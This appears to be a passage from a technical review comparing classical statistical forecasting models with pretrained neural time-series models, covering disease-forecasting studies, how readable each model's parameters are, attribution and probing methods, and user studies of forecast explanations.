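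The TS-Arena replay started new forecasts every day for a year, so good and bad weeks average out. The economic test has 1,818 outcomes from one 18-month period, so small real differences between methods would be hard to detect. Neither test included TBATS, so nobody has yet compared it with pretrained networks on the kind of series it was designed for in a test that rules out leakage.

### Field studies of infectious diseases

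Ebrahim and colleagues cite Chu, Szeto and Chung (2026), who compared six pretrained neural models with SARIMA on 11 years of influenza surveillance data from Hong Kong. Influenza there is hard to forecast with a seasonal model because the season starts at unpredictable times and a second peak can come in summer. Seasonal differencing works best when the peak comes at about the same time each year.

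A 2026 study of influenza-like illness in Beijing, *Fusing meteorological factors and baidu search index with an adapted deformtime model*, compared 11 models at four forecast horizons. The researchers adapted a neural network called DeformTime and gave it weather data and the volume of searches on Baidu, a Chinese search engine. The table compares the adapted model's mean absolute error with SARIMA's.

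| Days ahead | SARIMA | Adapted DeformTime |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 0.474 | 0.392 |
| 14 | 0.529 | 0.451 |
| 21 | 0.543 | 0.561 |
| 28 | 0.600 | 0.611 |

The adapted DeformTime network's error was 17% lower than SARIMA's one week ahead and 15% lower at two weeks, but slightly higher at three and four. This pattern would make sense if search and weather data help mainly with near-term forecasts. The original DeformTime had larger errors than SARIMA at one and two weeks. The ranking also depends on the error measure. At four weeks, an LSTM had a lower squared error than SARIMA (0.647 against 0.687), while the adapted network had a higher one (0.732).

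The Beijing result does not isolate the effect of the neural network, because SARIMA had only past case data. The evaluation covered 138 to 147 weeks, depending on the horizon, and about three winters is a small sample for judging how well a model predicts the timing and height of a yearly peak.

*A comparative study of time series foundation models*, published in September 2025, compared forecasts of weekly cases of hand, foot and mouth disease in Korea, Singapore and the Chinese city of Chongqing. ARIMA and the pretrained model Moirai were about equally accurate one week ahead. At five weeks, a version of TimesFM that received 100 weeks of history was best in all three places. A smaller TimesFM did well at ten weeks but did not improve with a longer history.

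One hundred weeks is less than two yearly cycles, and automatic classical models hardly ever select a seasonal pattern from monthly series that cover so few cycles. If ARIMA had the same history, its weakness at five weeks may reflect the short window rather than a general disadvantage on seasonal diseases. Indirect leakage is another possible explanation. Google trains TimesFM partly on search volumes, and searches for a disease tend to rise with case numbers. If the search data overlapped the test weeks, TimesFM's training data would have contained information about the outbreaks it had to forecast.

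Generalising from one disease or a few places is risky. *Influenza-Like Illness Forecasting Using Multisource Data*, a 2026 study from Hubei, China, notes that studies differ in data, error measures and design, which makes it hard to choose a model from the literature. Small sets of test data can also favour many different methods. Meyer and colleagues cite Roque and colleagues (2025), who found that a researcher could make 46% of the models compared look like the best by selectively picking four test datasets.

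## What can be read from each kind of model

On long monthly series, a pretrained network is about as accurate as a combination of classical models, so the choice between them may depend on which forecast people can explain. A model can be interpretable because a person can read its parameters, because its forecast splits into named parts, or because an analyst can compute an explanation afterwards. Classical and neural models differ most in how readable their parameters are.

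### Reading the parameters

A few numbers in a fitted classical model answer questions that a planner would ask.

| Question | ETS | SARIMA with a seasonal difference | TBATS |
|---|---|---|---|
| How fast does the seasonal pattern change? | γ: 0 means never | Θ: −1 means never, 0 means that each year copies the last | γ₁ and γ₂ for each season |
| Does growth level off? | φ below 1 | No single number; depends on *d*, *D* and the constant | φ and the long-run slope *b* |
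| Do seasonal swings grow with the level? | Letter A or M for the season | Only if the analyst took logarithms | ω |

Stoffer estimated a seasonal coefficient of −0.56 for airline passengers, which means that 44% of a forecast error in one month is added to the seasonal pattern for that month next year, on top of the change in level.

The equations also show why an interval is wide. In the quarterly ETS example, the 95% interval eight quarters ahead was ±8.8. Setting the trend weight β to zero gives ±5.2, so much of the width comes from the possibility that the slope will change. A manager who has reason to expect steady growth can treat the interval as too wide. A network's 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles do not come with this breakdown.

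Residual checks can reveal a bad fit. If a model has captured the pattern in a series, its one-step errors should look like noise. With 120 months of data, the correlation between noise and its own earlier values lies within about ±1.96/√120 = ±0.18 at 95% of lags. A correlation of 0.35 between errors 12 months apart means the model has missed part of the seasonal pattern, so the analyst can add a seasonal term. An analyst can run the same check on a network's past forecasts, but a network has no seasonal term to add. Passing the check is only weak evidence of a good model, because an overfitted model also leaves small, patternless errors.

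ARIMA coefficients are harder to read than the table suggests because they work in combination, so a lay reader who looks at only one can draw the wrong conclusion. In a model with an AR coefficient of 0.9 and an MA coefficient of −0.8, the two nearly cancel. A value 10 above its forecast then raises the next forecast by only 1, although the AR coefficient alone would suggest a long memory. With coefficients of 0.5 and −0.5, they cancel completely and the model describes pure noise.

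Automatic selection can also change the explanation abruptly. For monthly data, ETS with a season and no trend has 15 parameters, and simple exponential smoothing has three. AICc selects the seasonal model only if it makes the typical error at least 2.08 times smaller with 34 months of data, or 1.93 times smaller with 36. If including the season halves the error, the planner's report would switch from a flat forecast at 34 months to a full seasonal pattern at 36, although sales had hardly changed.

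Combining models makes the forecast more accurate but harder to explain. The mean of Theta, ETS and ARIMA was more accurate than either ETS or ARIMA alone on monthly M4 series, but a planner who wants to know how much of the December peak is seasonal would get different estimates from Theta and ETS and none from ARIMA. Arguments for classical models often cite the accuracy of a combination and the clarity of a single model, but no one model offers both.

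None of these parameters explains causes. A December factor of 1.38 does not show whether visitors come for the weather, the school holidays or cheap flights. If a shop moves its annual promotion from December to November, an ETS model will keep forecasting a December peak until it has seen enough forecast errors to correct the factor.

Pretrained networks offer nothing comparable. Ebrahim and colleagues note that TimesFM-3's 330 million parameters can't be interpreted individually and that outsiders can't inspect its training data, so they treat their explanations of its behaviour as interpretations rather than findings.

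ES-RNN, the hybrid that won M4, lies in between, because it keeps a readable level and seasonal factors for each series. In the earlier shop example, the level of 206 and the January factor of 0.8 give 165, and the network raises this by 2% to 168. A planner can therefore see how much the network contributes, but not why. The smoothing weights need more care, because training tunes them to suit the network, so an α of 0.3 does not mean the same thing as it does in ETS.

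### Splitting the forecast into named parts

Unlike SARIMA, ETS and TBATS split every forecast into a level, a trend and one or more seasons, but the same forecast can be split in more than one way. In the first worked example, the forecast of 109 was last year's 104 plus 5 of growth. The two-block version in the neural section reached the same 109 as a level of 120 minus 11 for the season. Both sums are correct, and there is no way to tell from the data which split is true. The same applies to the split between the two yearly patterns in the TBATS model of Turkish electricity demand.

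Neural networks can produce such parts too, if their designers restrict what each block can output. In the interpretable version of N-BEATS, the first group of blocks outputs a polynomial and the second outputs a sum of waves:

$$\hat y^{\text{trend}}_t=\sum_{i=0}^{p}\theta_i t^i,\qquad \hat y^{\text{season}}_t=\sum_{i=0}^{\lfloor H/2-1\rfloor}\Big[\theta_i\cos(2\pi it)+\theta_{i+\lfloor H/2\rfloor}\sin(2\pi it)\Big]$$

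Here *H* is the horizon, *t* runs from 0 to (*H* − 1)/*H* across the forecast, and *p* is 2 or 3, so the trend can bend only once or twice. The network uses the past values to compute separate coefficients θ for each part. The trend blocks subtract their reconstruction of the past values from the input before the seasonal blocks receive it.

The restriction had little effect on accuracy in the tests by Oreshkin and colleagues. On M4, the interpretable version had an OWA of 0.798 and the unrestricted one 0.797. On M3, it was slightly better than the unrestricted version, with an sMAPE of 12.43% against 12.47%. On tourism data it was worse, with a percentage error of 18.97% against 18.47%.

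These scores come from ensembles, which weakens the case. Each forecast is the median of 180 networks, and the median trend plus the median seasonal effect need not equal the median forecast. Suppose three networks forecast trends of 100, 110 and 130 and seasonal effects of +20, +15 and −10. Their totals are 120, 125 and 120, so the median forecast is 120, but the median trend plus the median seasonal effect is 125. A planner who wants parts that add up to the forecast has to use a single network or the mean of several, and the published scores are for neither.

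The label "seasonality" is also loose, because the waves repeat over the forecast horizon rather than the seasonal period. For monthly M4 data, with a horizon of 18, the waves have periods of 18, 9, 6 and fewer months, but none of 12. Together they can reproduce almost any 18-month path, including a steady slope. Oreshkin and colleagues plotted one series for each of six sampling frequencies. In those plots the trend was smooth and the season regular, whereas the two halves of the unrestricted network mixed trend and season. The parts look sensible, but only a test on simulated series with known components could show that they are right.

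A model's inputs also affect how it splits a series into trend, season and remainder. *Neural basis expansion analysis with exogenous variables* (2021) extends N-BEATS with outside variables and applies it to electricity prices in the Nordic market. Adding forecasts of electricity load and production made the unexplained remainder much smaller. A univariate model would have to assign that variation to the trend, the season or the noise.

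NeuralProphet, which Triebe and colleagues introduced in 2021, takes a similar approach. It builds on Prophet, which sums a piecewise linear trend, seasonal curves and holiday effects, and adds a component that depends on the latest observations. An analyst can plot each component. But last week's sales, for example, already contain the weekly pattern, so the added component can absorb some of the seasonality. When that happens, the plotted seasonal curve understates how seasonal the series is.

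The Temporal Fusion Transformer (Lim, Arık and colleagues, 2019) produces weights rather than components. One set of weights, which adds up to 1, shows how much the network draws on each input variable. These weights are less informative when the only inputs are one series and a calendar, because there are few variables to compare. The other set comes from attention. An ordinary transformer runs several attention calculations, called heads, in parallel. Each head transforms the data differently, so an average of their weights isn't meaningful. In the Temporal Fusion Transformer, all heads share one transformation, which gives a single weight for each past time step. On hourly electricity data, these weights peak at multiples of 24 hours, matching the daily cycle.

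A peak in the attention weights at a lag of one day is reassuring but doesn't prove that the network repeats yesterday's value. Attention acts on the output of an LSTM, which has already mixed in information from earlier hours, and later layers can still change the result. An ARIMA forecast is itself a weighted sum, so its weights show how much each term contributes.

### Explaining a forecast afterwards

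Attribution methods divide a forecast among the inputs of any model, however opaque. The best known, SHAP, uses the Shapley value from game theory, which shares out the proceeds of a joint effort. For *n* inputs, the contribution of input *i* is

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\big[f(S\cup\{i\})-f(S)\big]$$

where *N* is the set of all inputs and *f*(*S*) is the forecast when only the inputs in *S* have their real values and the rest have a baseline value. The formula averages the effect of revealing input *i* over every order in which the inputs could be revealed. With 60 months there are about 10¹⁸ subsets, so software estimates the average from a sample or uses shortcuts.

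In a linear model, each input's contribution is its weight times its distance from the baseline. The growth rule gives last year's first quarter a weight of 1.25. With the overall average of 112.5 as the baseline, that quarter contributes 1.25 × (104 − 112.5) = −10.6. The other three quarters of that year contribute +3.4, −5.1 and +6.4, and the year before contributes +2.5 in total. The contributions sum to −3.5, which is exactly the difference between the forecast of 109 and the baseline.

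The explanation is exact but hard to use. It doesn't show growth separately, because the growth of 5 is spread over all eight inputs. It also depends on the baseline. With a baseline of zero, last year's first quarter contributes +130. For a network, replacing one December with an average value also creates a series with a missing peak, unlike most of the training data, so the explanation may describe how the network reacts to unusual inputs.

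In *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020), Ismail, Gunady and colleagues ran an early test of whether attributions are faithful. They generated series in which only certain variables at certain time steps carried information, trained several kinds of network on them, and checked whether attribution methods identified those variables and time steps. The methods often failed, mainly because they did not separate which variable mattered from when it mattered. Scoring the time steps first and then the variables helped. The study used classification tasks with many variables, whereas a univariate forecast has only one. Its results are a reason for caution about attribution in general, but they don't measure how often SHAP misleads a sales forecaster.

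Another approach is to change the process that generates the data and check whether the forecast changes with it. *Causal Analysis for Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) did this with Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5. In one experiment, energy built up and was released at a threshold. Chronos-2 kept the resulting pattern at every setting, while TimesFM-2.5 smoothed it out and then lost it as the threshold rose. In another, the series switched between regimes, and both models eventually stopped reproducing the switches. Such experiments show when to distrust a model but don't explain how it works internally. Forecasters can run them on simulations of their own kind of data, such as a season that moves slightly earlier each year.

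### Looking inside pretrained models

Attribution links inputs to forecasts but doesn't show how the network gets from one to the other. Researchers have recently used tools from the study of language models to examine a network's hidden states, the lists of numbers that pass between its layers.

The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small linear model trained to predict a property of the series from the hidden states alone. In *Exploring Representations and Interventions in Time Series Foundation Models*, Wiliński, Goswami and colleagues (2024) trained probes to separate sine waves from straight lines in two pretrained model families, MOMENT and Chronos. In MOMENT, the separation was clear only at certain layers and required the whole series. Telling a rising trend from a falling one required only the first and last patches.

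The researchers then changed the models' forecasts. They subtracted the typical hidden states for straight lines from those for sine waves, multiplied the difference by a strength λ and added the result to the hidden states while the model processed a constant series. MOMENT and Chronos then forecast a wave instead of a flat line. The same method could add a trend, or a trend and a wave together. It worked only when the researchers changed the hidden states for every patch, and λ had to be about 0.1 for Chronos and 1 for MOMENT. *time2time* (2025) describes a similar method that copies the average and spread of the hidden states from one period, such as a rare event, into the forecast for another.

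Steering therefore gives users a cruder form of the control that ETS offers directly. In ETS, an analyst who expects growth can raise the trend *b* by 2 units a month and know how the forecast will change. The steering parameter λ has no units, so users have to find a suitable value by trial and error.

Recognising that a series is seasonal is easier than reading out the details of the season. Pandey, Neog and Jajoo (2025), in *On the Internal Semantics of Time-Series Foundation Models*, simulated seven kinds of series and tried to recover their parameters from the internal representations of Chronos and MOMENT. Linear probes recovered trend slopes, level shifts and the coefficient of an AR(1) process well, mostly by the second layer. They did worst on sums of sine waves and waves whose frequency changes over time, which are the closest to real seasons. They also did worse when a series combined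 two patterns. The networks may still contain the missing information, since a linear probe misses anything stored nonlinearly.

#### Features inside Chronos

Researchers use sparse autoencoders to look for patterns inside a network without listing them in advance. The autoencoders describe each hidden state as a sum of a few items, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Mishra (2026), in *Dissecting Chronos*, trained them at six points in the largest original Chronos model, with 8,192 features at each point and 64 active at a time. Mishra labelled the features by comparing their activity with simulated trends, seasons and jumps, then removed features and measured how much worse the forecasts became.

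| Part of the encoder | Features labelled seasonal | Features labelled upward jump | CRPS as Mishra removed up to 64 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early (block 5) | 12 | 66 | 7.05 to 21.54 |
| Middle (block 11) | 45 | 1,024 | 2.61 to 25.32 |
| Final (block 23) | 1,439 | 1,097 | 3.62 to 2.73 |

Removing features from the final block, where the seasonal features are concentrated, slightly improved the forecasts (lowered their CRPS). Removing features from the middle block, where jump features dominate, worsened them most. Mishra concludes that the model relies more on detecting abrupt changes than on recognising periodic patterns.

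That conclusion is surprising because Chronos is used for seasonal data, and the evidence for it is thin. The main experiments used 256 windows from one family of electricity-transformer datasets and four sample forecasts per window. Because 82.8% of the features received no label, a middle-layer feature that tracks the season in an unfamiliar way would not be counted. Mishra also reports that removing a single feature made the forecasts worse in all 392 trials. But in the larger set of trials on the final block, removing each of 200 different features raised CRPS by nearly the same amount, 2.37 with a standard deviation of 0.03. The increase therefore more likely came from the autoencoder's imperfect copy of the hidden states than from removing the features. The evidence from the middle block is more convincing, because removing the most influential feature there raised CRPS by 38.6, about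 30 times the median.

#### Small transformers may have little to find

Language models seem to store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features overlap, which researchers call superposition. Yıldırım (2026), in *Superposition Is Not Necessary*, looked for superposition in a one-layer version of PatchTST, a patch-based transformer, on eight standard datasets. If the model had many overlapping features, a larger dictionary should recover more of them and preserve the forecasts better. Making the dictionary eight times larger changed the forecast error by an average of 0.2%. Making the ten most active features five times stronger moved the forecasts by only about 0.03 standard deviations.

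Yıldırım argues that these datasets do not require the rich internal structure that transformers build for language, which would help explain why simple linear models do so well on them. The study is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because it covers only one part of one small network, and information could bypass that part. Its findings also don't carry over to large pretrained models, which have to handle thousands of kinds of series.

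*TSAE* (Liu and Xie, 2026) adapts the autoencoder to time series, for instance by discouraging features from switching on and off between similar neighbouring patches. This version reproduced PatchTST's forecasts better than four other autoencoders, with errors 4% to 26% lower than the next best on three datasets. It was not consistently better at finding features that matched measurable properties such as slope or volatility. Reproducing the hidden states accurately therefore doesn't ensure that the features are meaningful.

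#### Information that a probe finds but the forecast does not need

A probe's success doesn't always show that the network has learned something. If hourly and daily series look different, for example, a probe could tell them apart from the raw data alone. In *What Does an Observability Foundation Model Know?*, Mavani, Atri and Ji (2026) checked for this in Toto, a pretrained model for computer-monitoring data. They compared probes on Toto's hidden states with models they trained directly on the raw series. The scores below run from 0 to 1.

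| Property | Probe on Toto | Best model on raw data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling interval, short or medium | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| Type of measurement | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Field, such as database or infrastructure | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Number of series recorded together | 0.47 | 0.96 |

The sampling interval was easier to read from Toto's hidden states, which matters for seasonality because hourly and five-minute series have different seasonal periods. The hidden states gave no advantage for reading the field and were far worse for reading the number of series.

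The researchers then tested whether the forecast depends on the information a probe can read. They trained a probe to predict sudden bursts, then blended the hidden states of a quiet series with those of either a bursty series or a randomly chosen one. The bursty donor raised the probe's prediction more than the random donor did, as intended, but it did not consistently produce burstier forecasts than the random donor. MOMENT showed the same mismatch when the researchers repeated the test with closely matched donors and measured forecast error instead of burstiness.

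Wiliński and colleagues did change forecasts, which seems to contradict Mavani and colleagues, but the two studies used different methods. Wiliński and colleagues pushed every layer towards a pure sine wave on artificial data, while Mavani and colleagues changed a single layer on real data. A strong push can make a model forecast a wave, but that doesn't show that the model uses the same mechanism to forecast December sales. This question doesn't arise with SARIMA, because its coefficients specify the whole calculation.

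### Do explanations help people?

Many companies let staff adjust statistical forecasts by hand, so explaining the forecasts clearly might prevent bad adjustments. Feddersen (2024) tested this in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems* with about 230 online participants, selected for experience or ambitions in management or sales. Each reviewed 14-day Prophet forecasts for three food products from the M5 data and earned a bonus for improving them.

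One group saw only the forecast, a second also saw its parts, and a third could see and edit the parts. For Memorial Day 2016, for example, the parts were a level of 72, minus 28.4 for the time of year, minus 16.5 for Mondays and plus 43.1 for the holiday, which add up to about 70.

| Design | Forecasts adjusted | Size of adjustments | Error relative to the original forecast | Satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
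| Forecast only | 86% | 0.38 | 1.07 | 5.13 |
| Parts visible | 78% | 0.25 | 1.05 | 4.74 |
| Parts visible and editable | 62% | 0.32 | 1.08 | 4.31 |

A value above 1 in the error column means the adjustments made the forecasts worse. Seeing the parts led to smaller adjustments, but the differences in accuracy were not significant. People who saw no explanation reported the highest satisfaction. Those who could edit the parts reported the lowest understanding of the model, perhaps because the tools showed them how much they didn't know.

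The experiment was close to a worst case for human judgement, because participants had no information that the model lacked and the bonus rewarded them for making changes anyway. A sales manager may have such information, such as next week's promotion, and the split might help them avoid counting a holiday twice. Feddersen's review also describes an older program that led users through trend and season step by step. Their forecasts were about as accurate as statistical ones.

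Other studies find that explanations improve understanding more reliably than decisions. In *Why Does My Model Fail?* (2019), explanations helped users in retail forecasting understand why a model made large errors, but did not change their trust in it or their support for using it. *Hierarchical Neural Additive Models for Interpretable Demand Forecasts* (2024) cites a case study by Vössing and colleagues in which a transparent interface helped managers calibrate their adjustments. It also says there is little behavioural research on forecasts that are split into parts.

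Practitioners' trust also depends on more than a readable model. Surveys in *Forecasting* (2020), a large review of the field, list graphs and reasons for the forecast, the forecaster's competence, the user's own knowledge and the use of forecast combinations. A combination, however, is harder to explain than any of its members.

### Is clarity worth some accuracy?

A utility may have to justify its demand forecast to a regulator, and a bank's reviewers may want to recompute a figure that an analyst produced two years ago. A reviewer can recompute an airline model's forecast with a calculator. The forecast of 111.7 in the quarterly example came from three past values, three past errors and two coefficients. Recomputing a pretrained model's forecast requires the exact weights and software version, and the reviewer still can't tell from the result why the figure is what it is. Hyndman calls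 well-built statistical models transparent and easy to explain, and lists limited interpretability among the drawbacks of pretrained models. He adds that benchmarks rarely report how users detect and explain failures.

Reading a model can also reveal a failure before any outcome is observed. In the simulations with 24 months of seasonal data, AutoETS did badly because it chose non-seasonal models. The selected model's name, such as ETS(A,N,N), would have shown that the forecast ignored the season. When TimesFM-3 forecast a decline on a series that had levelled off, its parameters could not have revealed the problem, and only the forecast itself looked wrong.

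People who put tested performance first reply that a model's parameters can be easy to read and still misleading. In the same simulations, a software fault made the Python version of AutoETS estimate a seasonal weight near zero. An analyst would have read this as a fixed seasonal pattern, although the pattern was drifting. A test on held-back data would have caught the mistake. But tests cover only the conditions in the test period, so a year of good scores is little evidence of how a network will perform after a shop changes its opening hours.

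If an auditor prefers a readable model, the loss of accuracy depends on the data. The loss is small or nil on long monthly series, where AutoARIMA came close to the pretrained networks. It is larger on fev-bench, whose data are mostly hourly, daily and weekly. There the networks were well ahead of even a combination of classical models, and a single readable model was further behind still. Results for interpretable N-BEATS suggest that even a network can split its forecast into parts with almost no loss of accuracy, but those parts describe the forecast and don't show how the network calculated it.

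The evidence that readable models help their users is much weaker. Feddersen's participants were no more accurate with an explanation, and none of these user studies measured whether auditors find more errors in a SARIMA model than in a neural network. The studies therefore don't show that people make better decisions with a model they can read. The case for readable models in audited settings rests mainly on being able to recompute and justify a figure, which classical models clearly allow.
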